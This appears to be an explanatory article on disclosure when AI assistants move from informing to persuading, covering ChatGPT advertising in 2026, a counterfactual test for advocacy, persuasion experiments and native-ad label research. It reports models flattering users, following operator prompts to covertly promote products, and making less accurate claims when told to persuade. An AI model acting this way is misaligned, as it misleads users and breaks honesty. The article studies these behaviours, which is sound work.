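# Disclosure when AI assistants shift from informing to persuading

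## How an assistant's answer can come to argue a case

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary prose, and people mostly read the answers as information. The same assistants can write text that promotes a product, wins support for a policy or flatters the person asking, and such text looks like any other answer. A disclosure is a notice that tells the user something about an answer's origin, such as that a machine wrote it or that a company paid for it. How much a disclosure can do depends on where the answer's slant came from and whether anyone knows about it.

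Consider a student with $900 who asks an assistant which laptop to buy for university. Here is one possible answer, about two invented laptops:

> The Calder Air ($740) and the Norvane 14 ($890) both suit university work and have the same processor. The Norvane runs for about 14 hours on a charge, compared with 10 for the Calder, and is 200 grams lighter. The Calder has more storage. If you will usually be near a socket, the Calder is the better buy.

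And here is another:

> Battery life and weight matter most for university work, because you will carry the laptop all day. The Norvane 14 ($890) runs for about 14 hours on a charge and weighs 1.2 kg, which puts it ahead of other laptops at its price. Cheaper models exist, but many need charging by the afternoon.

Every statement in both answers could be true, and neither sounds like an advertisement. The first is a report, meaning an answer whose content reflects the evidence and the user's question. The second is advocacy, meaning an answer whose content serves to move the user towards a belief or choice that someone fixed in advance. It names two criteria on which the Norvane wins, presents them as the ones that count, and leaves out the Calder, an omission the student cannot see from the answer. A careless but honest assistant might have produced the same words, but here they are advocacy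 because somebody, or something, had settled on the Norvane before she asked.

### Where a slant can enter

In the simplest case, Norvane's maker pays the company that runs the assistant, and the assistant recommends the Norvane. Both firms know about the arrangement, but the student knows only if one of them tells her. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish this from two cases that can look identical to the user. A platform may favour its own products without outside payment, or an outsider may doctor a product description or web page that the assistant later retrieves. When an outsider does this, the company running the assistant may not know about it either. They argue that paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preference for antitrust enforcement, and outside tampering for better security.

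A slant can also come from the operator, the company or campaign that deploys an assistant and gives it standing instructions. These instructions make up the system prompt, which the model receives along with the user's messages and which the user normally does not see. A shop that builds its assistant on another firm's model can tell it to bring up the Norvane whenever a customer mentions university. The operator knows about this instruction, but the firm that built the model may never check for it, and no advertiser needs to have paid for it. Models often follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues, reports that most of the 23 leading models in that experiment recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after only a soft nudge. The exact share should be treated with some caution because small choices in setting up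 this sort of test can change the result a lot, which was one reason for revisiting the experiment.

Training is harder to inspect. The developer, the company that builds the model, adjusts it over a vast number of examples until its answers score well on measures the developer has chosen. A developer could deliberately use this process to make answers favour the company's own products. Answers could also come to favour famous brands by accident, because the training text mentions them more often. In that case, perhaps nobody would know about the preference, and an auditor would find no instruction or invoice to reveal it.

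Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the student writes that she has her heart set on a Norvane and asks whether it is a good choice. A sycophantic model will collect reasons to say yes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found this tendency in five leading assistants of the time. They traced it partly to training on human ratings, because raters tended to favour answers that matched a user's stated views. Nobody intended to mislead the student, but she is poorly placed to notice that the answer argues for a conclusion she supplied.

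Finally, users ask for persuasive text outright, such as a cover letter, a speech against a new road, or a sales page. The user knows the text is advocacy, but people who later read or hear it may mistake it for a neutral report.

Qiu and Mei give the commercial kind of slant a precise definition. Let *x* be a product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation, and π an intervention such as a paid placement. The influence of π is then

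P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*),

the chance that the assistant recommends the product (or the user selects it) with the intervention in place, minus the chance without it. The "do" means that someone imposes the condition, as in an experiment, and ∅ stands for no intervention. If an assistant would recommend the Norvane in 30 of 100 conversations like the student's, and a payment raises that to 70, the influence is 40 percentage points. The definition is about a policy over many conversations. It does not settle whether any single answer would have come out differently, and some of those 70 students would have heard about the Norvane anyway. An individual user is worse off still, since she sees one answer and never the baseline.

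### Why a chat differs from a page with advertisements

*Advertising in AI Chatbots*, which Snyder wrote on behalf of the NAI, a self-regulatory body for the advertising industry, compares chatbots with news articles and search results. An article or search result exists before the reader arrives, with advertisements beside it as a separate layer, and readers have had years to learn to tell the two apart. A chatbot's answer is generated only when the user asks, in what looks like a private exchange, and the system acts as an adviser or even a confidant. It may also ask clarifying questions, which lead the user to reveal more.

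An assistant also answers in a single voice, while a search page lists a dozen sources, and a reader who distrusts one can click on the next. Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*, says the boundary between recommending and promoting matters more in a chatbot because of this single voice. If the assistant that explained processors to the student also promotes the Norvane, the trust it earned by explaining carries over to the promotion.

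An assistant can also adapt its argument to the user. A search may reveal that someone wants a hotel. A conversation with a chatbot may reveal that the person is planning a family holiday on a fixed budget, dislikes long flights and is torn between two destinations, to use an example from Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The assistant can use these details to help, but it can also use them to choose the argument most likely to persuade that person. Two users who compared notes would then find different pitches.

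A slant in an assistant's prose has no visible border like the box around an ad. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, each harder to see than the last. In the laptop case, the assistant might name the Norvane (product mention), or name no brand but dwell on battery life, where the Norvane happens to win (framing). It might steer the student to one shop's checkout (behavioural redirection) or, over many conversations, leave her with the idea that a serious student needs an expensive laptop (preference shaping). A product mention can be labelled, but it is much less clear what a label for emphasis would attach to. Qiu and Mei worry that "users cannot discount what they cannot perceive". Users may miss the influence even when a brand is named, as experiments have found that they often overlook paid recommendations woven into a reply. Qiu and Mei do not treat all commercial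 influence as harmful, though. A user short of time may be glad to hear of a relevant product, whether or not the mention is paid for.

### What people know about persuasion

The usual account of how people handle persuasion comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people develop, from childhood on, a working theory of who tries to persuade them, what those people want, which methods they use, and how to respond. Someone shopping for a laptop draws on this "persuasion knowledge" together with what she knows about laptops and about the shop and the salesman.

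The model centers on a change of meaning. When a salesman says that only two laptops are left, a shopper may at first take the remark as a fact about stock. Once it occurs to her that salesmen mention low stock to hurry people, she sees the remark as a tactic and may start to wonder about his other remarks too. Friestad and Wright called what she does next coping, which can include buying the laptop if she decides that it is good even though the salesman is pushy.

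If the model is right, persuasion knowledge has no effect until something activates it, and a chat that resembles advice offers few cues to do so. A disclosure can supply one. However, it can only activate knowledge that users already have. People have had decades to learn how salesmen and television commercials persuade, but only a few years with chatbots. Even if the student is told that an assistant has a stake in her choice, she may have no idea what to look for.

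### Four kinds of disclosure, and three steps

The notices that companies and lawmakers use, or might use, differ in what they reveal.

| Disclosure | What the user learns | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | She is dealing with an AI or reading AI-written text | "You are chatting with an AI." |
| Sponsorship | Someone paid for a recommendation or its placement | "Norvane paid for this recommendation." |
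| Intent | The assistant is trying to persuade her, and of what | "This assistant is trying to sell you a Norvane." |
| Tactic | Which persuasive technique is in use, at the moment of use | "That comparison left out the cheaper laptops." |

An identity disclosure would be equally accurate on both of the student's answers, so it cannot help her tell them apart. A sponsorship disclosure applies when Norvane's maker has paid, but not when a shop uses its system prompt to push its own stock. An intent disclosure covers that second case. Neither sponsorship nor intent disclosure covers sycophancy, which involves no sponsor or campaign, so a notice would have to name the technique itself, as in "This reply follows the preference you expressed." If training introduced a slant by accident, no one can disclose it until someone finds it.

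Any disclosure has to succeed at three steps: the user sees it (noticing), understands that the content is advocacy (recognition), and is then less persuaded by the content (resistance). Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. She may see the word "sponsored" and take it for the name of a product category, or understand it perfectly and buy the Norvane anyway. Snyder sets the standard at recognition, asking whether the user "actually understands" sponsored content as such. That seems a better target than resistance, because a user who understands the pitch and accepts it may have made a good decision.

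### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

OpenAI is running the largest experiment in chatbot advertising. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The standard ad appears below the answer, separated from it and labelled "Sponsored", which is a sponsorship disclosure in the sense above.

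Snyder's screenshots from May 2026 show a Volkswagen ad with a line below it stating that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a link to four screens of explanation. The link was missing under a Hilton ad. A menu on the Hilton ad let the user hide it, report it, read about it or ask ChatGPT a question about it. Asking a question brings the advertiser's product into the conversation itself, where the assistant's independence matters most.

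The ChatGPT ads programme reached eight more countries by mid-August, then 31 in Europe, then India. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, counted 63 countries on OpenAI's list in late September. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89, with more than 100,000 advertisers to date and 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week. Annualised ad revenue had passed $1 billion by the end of August.

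The rules on subject matter also changed. In February OpenAI ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics. By June, as Snyder records, its policy allowed ads for financial, medical and legal services from advertisers it had approved individually. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. OpenAI restricts what advertisers may sell separately from which conversations may carry ads, and the June policy still aimed to keep ads out of conversations about a user's personal health.

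The ads have also begun to appear in places other than under the answer. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format with product pictures that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) described a test of ads in the processing time between prompts. Later that month, OpenAI widened its standard ad and opened ads with several images to all advertisers (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) had already announced a plan to let businesses reach users "in more native ways". In the trade, native advertising means paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it, though OpenAI may have meant something milder.

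OpenAI has repeatedly promised, in nearly the same words, that ads are clearly labeled, stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. The design OpenAI describes is consistent with that promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads and uses a language model to read the chat and nominate candidates. Information passes from the conversation to the ads, but the design is meant to stop it from passing back.

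Critics doubt that the separation will last, or that it covers enough. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by dfewer for the Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC, argues that an advertiser is a second customer, and that a developer with two customers will come to shape the tool for the one with the money. If that happened, the influence would probably come through training and product decisions, without advertisers changing individual answers, so separating the two pieces of software would not stop it. The public evidence so far does not support this prediction. Still, even if OpenAI keeps its promise to the letter, the promise addresses only one of several sources of slant.

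Outside researchers have started to check who gets the ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined the question in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, published by the Brookings Institution in October. In August, the three and Ro Encarnación had published an audit that used 91 simulated accounts, built to resemble users of different incomes and races. According to Communicate Online, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and drew 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. Lower-income accounts saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so a gap of $50,000 would cut the odds to a little over a third (0.98 to the power of 50 is about 0.36). The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell why income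 mattered, though advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated users talked about might explain it. They also confirmed that the ads were clearly separated from the answers.

Google places ads from its existing search and shopping campaigns above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its results pages, and in some countries inside them. It also runs ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reported on a count of the AI Mode ads in November. In January, Google denied having any current plans for ads in the Gemini app, a separate product, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

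For the other assistants, Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' official positions as of May 2026. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's reply and introduces them with what it calls an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. This separates the ad from the reply less clearly than a plain box would, because the explanation addresses the user's situation. Meta has disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI's replies, but may use what people tell the assistant to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms. Perplexity shows product cards and handles purchases, and says advertisers cannot pay to appear among the cards. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of a paid ad product in Grok, xAI's assistant.

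Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies and no product placements that the user did not ask for. This commitment covers Anthropic's own assistant. A shop that builds a sales assistant on a Claude model still writes its own system prompt, which can tell the assistant to promote the shop's products.

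## Deciding whether an answer reports or advocates

A shop can give even an ad-free model sales instructions, so users have to judge each answer for themselves. They can't tell a report from advocacy by whether the answer is true, whether it sounds like a pitch, or whether it changed their mind, though most people rely on these cues.

### Why truth, tone and effect are poor guides

Accuracy does not settle whether an answer reports or advocates, though it matters for its own sake and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the view in 2026 that users expect it from assistants. An advocate can choose which true facts to present. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives the example of a question about regulation. An assistant could answer with consumer protection, accountability and long-term stability, or with compliance costs, paperwork and lost flexibility, and both answers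 could survive a fact-check. Anyone who wanted to sway readers would only have to make one set of facts more likely to appear. An answer that contains an error can still be a report, as when an assistant misreads a specification sheet and says the Norvane has 16 hours of battery life.

Tone is even easier to control. People associate advertising with superlatives and urgency, so an answer without them feels neutral. The answer that pushed the Norvane was calm, and an operator can ask for a calm tone in the same system prompt that names the product. An honest answer can also be enthusiastic.

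Whether an answer changes a reader's mind doesn't settle whether it reports or advocates. Suppose the student arrives wanting a Norvane, reads the fair comparison and buys a Calder. The answer changed her mind, as good information often does. A sales pitch, meanwhile, advocates even if she ignores it. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, ran into this problem. Its default behaviours, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, that would stop an assistant from correcting a student who has mixed up the two battery lives. In a later version, OpenAI told its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". That wording is closer to the right test because it concerns where the conclusion came from.

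### The counterfactual test

A better test is to change the assistant's sponsor or goal, keep the facts and the user's needs fixed, and see whether the answer changes. Any part that changes is advocacy, and if nothing changes, the answer is a report.

In the laptop case, the facts are the prices and specifications, and the needs are those of a student with $900 who is starting university. Now suppose that Calder's maker pays instead of Norvane's. An assistant that follows the money might write:

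> Price and storage matter most for university work, because you will have other things to buy and years of files to keep. The Calder Air ($740) has plenty of storage and leaves you $160. Some laptops have longer battery life, but they cost more, and most lecture halls have sockets.

The laptops and the student are the same as before, but the criteria that "matter most" have changed with the sponsor. A fair comparison would be the same whoever the sponsor was. The Norvane still runs longer, the Calder has more storage, and the advice depends on whether the student will usually be near a socket.

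Models word their answers differently from one run to the next, so a proper comparison takes many runs. Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence can be widened for this purpose, from recommendations to any feature *f* of the answer, such as mentioning the Calder or putting battery life first. With *e* for the evidence, *u* for the user's question and needs, and *g* and *g*′ for two different goals, the quantity of interest is

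P(*f* | *e*, *u*, *g*) − P(*f* | *e*, *u*, *g*′).

The wider version also picks up emphasis and omission, which account for most of the persuasion in the Norvane answer. A sales instruction might reduce the number of answers that mention the Calder from 95 in 100 to 40.

One advantage of the test is that nobody has to know the right answer to use it. There may be no neutral view on whether a town should build a new road. But if a construction firm and a residents' group deploy the same model, and the two assistants give the same resident different facts, at least one assistant is advocating.

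Every answer involves selection, so none is purely a report. The test distinguishes selection based on the evidence and the user's needs from selection that serves somebody's goal. It is harder to defend when the assistant's scope is limited. A shop's assistant recommends only what the shop sells, so moving it to another shop will change its answer even if it is fair. It seems reasonable to count the stock among the facts, provided the customer knows that the recommendations cover only that shop's stock. If she believes the assistant has surveyed the whole market, the restriction misleads her.

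The student cannot run the test because she cannot change who pays. The operator can run it by deleting its sales instruction and comparing the answers. Auditors have to approximate it from outside, for example by swapping the brand names in otherwise identical questions.

Even a clear result does not show what caused it, a difficulty Camargo calls the inference attribution problem. Suppose a model is about to name a laptop and gives "Norvane" a probability of 0.3 and "Calder" 0.7. It computes these probabilities from numerical scores, which the company running the model can adjust before the system picks a word. Adding 0.85 to Norvane's score and subtracting 0.85 from Calder's swaps the two probabilities. In general, adding log(*Q*/*P*) to each word's score turns the model's own probabilities *P* into any desired probabilities *Q*, as long as the model already gave every wanted word some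 chance. A different model that had learned *Q* in training would produce exactly the same answers without any adjustment, so an outsider cannot distinguish the two systems by their outputs alone. Camargo's argument is mathematical and does not show that any company adjusts scores this way, but it means that an outsider who finds a slant may be unable to say which source a disclosure should name.

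### Persuading with facts

The best evidence on how chatbots persuade comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers ran three experiments with 42,357 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people joined more than one experiment, and counting them once for each gives a total of 76,977 participants.

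Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a stance chosen in advance from a set of 707, so these conversations were advocacy by design. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

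For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. In five others, they told it to tell stories, point to signs that similar people agreed, build arguments on the participant's moral values, listen at length before arguing, or use techniques from parliamentary debates. In the last prompt, they described all these strategies and let the model choose.

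The information prompt worked best, moving participants by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The runner-up beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points, and the prompts for moral reframing and extended listening did worse than the basic one. The experiment tested only models' use of these techniques, which may work better when people use them.

The number of checkable claims seems to explain much of the difference. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all their experimental conditions.

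Accuracy fell as the models made more claims. The researchers used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, even though the models had been instructed to persuade. But for the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% compared with 70% in one experiment, and 72% compared with 82% in another.

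The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When told to make things up, one large model made claims that were less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of solid ones and continues with less reliable ones.

Other methods mattered less than one might expect. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point, which suggests that personalised persuasion may be a smaller worry than simply supplying facts, at least in politics. Training a model with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points. Using a second model to predict and select the most persuasive reply at each turn added 2.3 points for the open models, and this too made their claims slightly less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of methods moved people by 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per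 conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found much the same pattern. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, beating even champion debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Because the limits also changed message length and speed, this does not show that the number of claims was the cause.

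In the follow-up, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so anyone who took emphasis as a sign of persuasion would have been more likely to suspect the humans.

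Both projects studied people who had agreed to take part in online surveys, and most users may never spend ten minutes debating policy with a chatbot. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the follow-up five to ten months later. Changing opinions is also different from changing behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action. In their own fundraising experiment, though, an AI that explained concretely what donations achieve raised more money than professional canvassers.

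For opinions on policy, the most persuasive style appears to be the one that looks most like informing. This is a problem for the persuasion knowledge model, in which people protect themselves by recognising a tactic. People may recognise flattery or false urgency as tactics, but not a list of relevant facts, because facts are what they wanted. Disclosing the tactic is also harder, because a notice that said "this assistant is giving you many facts" would apply equally to an honest report. A useful notice would have to identify the facts the assistant left out.

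### Hard cases

If a user asks for a speech against a new road, the speech is advocacy, because a request for one in favour would have produced the opposite argument. But the user chose that goal himself, so a notice telling him this would add nothing. A further check is to keep the request the same and change the operator. If a construction firm's assistant writes a weaker speech against the road than a neutral operator's would, the firm's goal has influenced a text that the user thinks of as his own.

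A blunt recommendation can still be a report. "Buy the Calder" is a report if the assistant would have written it even with Norvane's maker paying. This is hardest to judge when the sponsor's product really is the best choice, because the payment and the evidence then favor the same answer. Varying the user's needs can separate the two. If Calder's maker is paying and the assistant still recommends the Calder to someone it doesn't suit, such as a person who works outdoors all day, the payment is probably responsible. Even if the payment made no difference, the student may want to know about it, since she has no way to check whether it did.

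An assistant that urges a man with chest pain to call an ambulance is trying hard to change what he does, and it may frighten him. It is still reporting, because its conclusion depends on his symptoms and would be the same whoever ran the assistant. If his only symptom were a runny nose, the assistant should not urge him to get care. If a chain of private clinics ran the assistant and it recommended an appointment anyway, it would be advocating. An assistant that sends everyone to a doctor because its developer fears being sued is also advocating, even though it seems prudent.

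Researchers have built chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also argue people into them. A chatbot instructed to reduce someone's belief is an advocate, because its operator chose the conclusion before the conversation began and could have chosen the opposite one. It is an advocate even if the conclusion is true, since advocacy describes how an answer came about. It is less clear whether such a chatbot should announce its aim. An assistant without that instruction might give nearly the same answer to a direct question about the theory, in which case the announcement would tell the user little about the answer's content, though it would still explain why the chatbot keeps returning to the subject.

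A one-sided answer can still report rather than advocate. If someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, a good answer is yes, with the evidence, and it would be the same whoever deployed the assistant. An assistant that offered "both sides" because a tobacco company had deployed it would be advocating, even if it sounded balanced.

Flattery involves no sponsor, so the test instead changes the user's stated opinion and keeps everything else fixed. If the student says she thinks the Norvane is better and gets reasons to buy it, then says she thinks the Calder is better and gets reasons to buy that, the assistant is arguing for whatever she already believes. But a remark can express a need as well as an opinion. "I have my heart set on the Norvane" is also evidence that she would enjoy owning one. A fair answer can take that into account, but what it tells her about the battery should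 stay the same.

### Advocacy and manipulation

Advocacy can be open and reasonable, as a lawyer's closing speech usually is. Manipulation is a more serious charge, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how it differs from rational persuasion.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that whether an act is manipulative depends on the intention behind it. He holds that people's minds should meet certain ideals. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals as the manipulator understands them. A salesman who stirs up a fear he considers baseless is manipulating his customer, but one who shares the fear is not.

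A test that depends on the speaker's view of what people ought to believe is hard to apply to a language model, since it is unclear whether a model has any such view. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition based on behaviour instead, under which a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information.

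The choice between these accounts affects what disclosing an intent to persuade can achieve. Suppose a shop's AI assistant announces "I am trying to sell you a Norvane" and then invents a deadline for the offer. On Carroll and colleagues' definition, the assistant might no longer count as manipulative, because its aim is open, unless the invented deadline is itself covert enough. On El-Sayed and colleagues' account, it is still manipulative despite the disclosure, because the deadline is false and exploits a fear of missing out.

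Accounts of manipulation also disagree about sycophancy. An assistant can be sycophantic without anyone at the developer intending to mislead, so it is hard to identify a manipulator in Noggle's sense. But praise that makes a weak argument feel strong counts as manipulation on accounts that define it as exploiting a bias, regardless of intent.

The hidden pitch for the Norvane is difficult for all three accounts. It contains only relevant facts, so under El-Sayed and colleagues' account it is objectionable only if leaving out the Calder counts as misrepresentation. Under Noggle's account, the judgment depends on whether the writer of the system prompt thought the student should consider the Calder. Carroll and colleagues' definition fits best, because the assistant acts as if it had a reason to influence her and conceals that reason. The counterfactual test avoids this dispute because it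 depends only on whether the goal shaped the answer, which is usually enough to decide whether the student should know about the goal.

### The developers' written rules

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now follows five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

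The new text also addresses steering users for their own good. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. By this standard, an assistant could urge the man with chest pain to get help but should not distort the facts to make sure that he does.

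The rules on neutrality are weaker than they may look, because their force depends largely on who can switch them off. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from the operator (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), then those from the user. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, records that an earlier version made an objective point of view a user-level default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets both operators and users explicitly override such defaults. Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged in October 2026.

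Certain red lines override these defaults, and they too are unchanged. OpenAI prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. An instruction to favour the Norvane probably falls well short of that. OpenAI also promises users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, that they can learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but it only encourages operators to offer the same transparency. An assistant could therefore promote the Norvane on a shop's instructions, leave the student unaware of them and still comply with the Model Spec.

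Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself unless there is a reason to share them. It should also avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Operators can change some of these defaults, but they may not have Claude manipulate users against the users' own interests. The constitution also offers the rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This is close to testing whether the influence would still work if Claude disclosed its intent.

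Models do not always follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed 79% of its rules on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. These results are compatible, because a model can give balanced answers by default and still argue too readily for a side it is told to take. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

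## What native advertising taught about wording and placing labels

A shop that decides to tell the student about its sales instruction must also choose the notice's wording, position and size. Much of the evidence on those choices comes from native advertising on news websites, where a short label may be all that distinguishes a paid article from the journalism around it. Researchers ran the main experiments between 2014 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

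In most of these experiments, people read a paid article, and the researchers then ask whether they saw any advertising on the page. Anyone who says yes has to explain where it was and how they could tell. The strictest researchers count a reader as recognizing the ad only if the explanation mentions the article or its label, because some people remember banner ads that were not there.

Few readers recognized native advertising in the two experiments that Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran for *Going Native* (2016). In the first, 242 people saw one ordinary story and one paid article that quoted an executive of an invented company. Only 17 of them, or 7%, identified the paid article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the second, which used eye tracking, 17% did. Writers who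 cite the paper give the rate as either "under 8%", which is true only of the first experiment, or "fewer than 1 in 5", which is true of both.

A larger experiment had a similar result. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, surveyed a representative sample of 800 US adults in early 2017. The participants read an article about mobile banking, sponsored by Bank of America, on a page styled after Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Of these participants, 738 saw a labelled version, and the rest saw the article with a reporter's name and an ordinary display ad. Only 9% of the 738 recognised the article as advertising. A second paper by Amazeen and Wojdynski reports that fewer than 1 in 10 of 738 adults recognised the ad, but these are the same 738 people, so it does not independently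 confirm the first.

The true rate may be somewhat higher than 9% because, as Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge, some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean banners and answered no. In *Going Native* (2017), a law review article with the same short title as the earlier paper, Hyman and Franklyn showed people 16 native ads mixed with regular ads and unpaid content. On average, 37% thought the native ads were paid content, compared with 81% for the regular ads. Asking people whether something is paid content prompts them to consider that it might be, which may explain part of the gap between 37% and 9%. Even with that prompt, most people did not recognize the native ads as paid content.

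### The words

In their first experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tested four kinds of label wording in three positions. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise the ad when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used "brand voice" or "presented by". The direction of the effect is believable, but the figure of seven is rough because only 17 people recognised the ad at all. If the groups were of equal size, about 15 of those people saw the clearer wording and 2 saw the vaguer wording.

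Amazeen and Wojdynski's larger sample gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Recognition was 3.4% with "partner content", 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with the most explicit label, "paid advertisement from" followed by the bank's name. Most of the gain came from dropping the vague phrase "partner content". Amazeen and Wojdynski compared both clearer labels with "partner content" but not with each other, so it is unclear whether the 2.2-point difference between them is real.

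Other results on wording are less consistent. Amazeen and Wojdynski mention two earlier experiments in which more explicit wording made no difference to recognition. In *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (2022), an experiment with 600 US adults, readers who saw "advertisement" thought the sponsorship was more transparent than readers who saw "brand voice" did. This supports the preference for plain words, but perceived transparency is not the same as recognition, though the two are related.

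For the shop, this is a reason to avoid a label such as "Norvane partner pick", which could mean either an editor's choice or a paid placement. "Paid advertisement from Norvane" makes clear who paid and what for. "Sponsored" works better than the vague phrases, but surveys that Amazeen and Wojdynski cite found that many people do not realise it means somebody paid for the content.

### The position

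In the eye-tracking experiment, 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 90% at one in the middle of the article and 60% at one at the bottom. Labels in the middle or at the bottom also led to more recognition than labels at the top. Wojdynski and Evans found that position affected recognition at least partly by changing whether people looked at the label.

This was awkward for publishers, who mostly put their labels at the top. A likely reason is that people start at the headline and skip anything above it, but come across a label between two paragraphs as they read. The label's design may also have helped. Netimperative, a trade publication, says the middle label was in an outlined box. If the other labels had no box, some of the advantage came from the box rather than the position.

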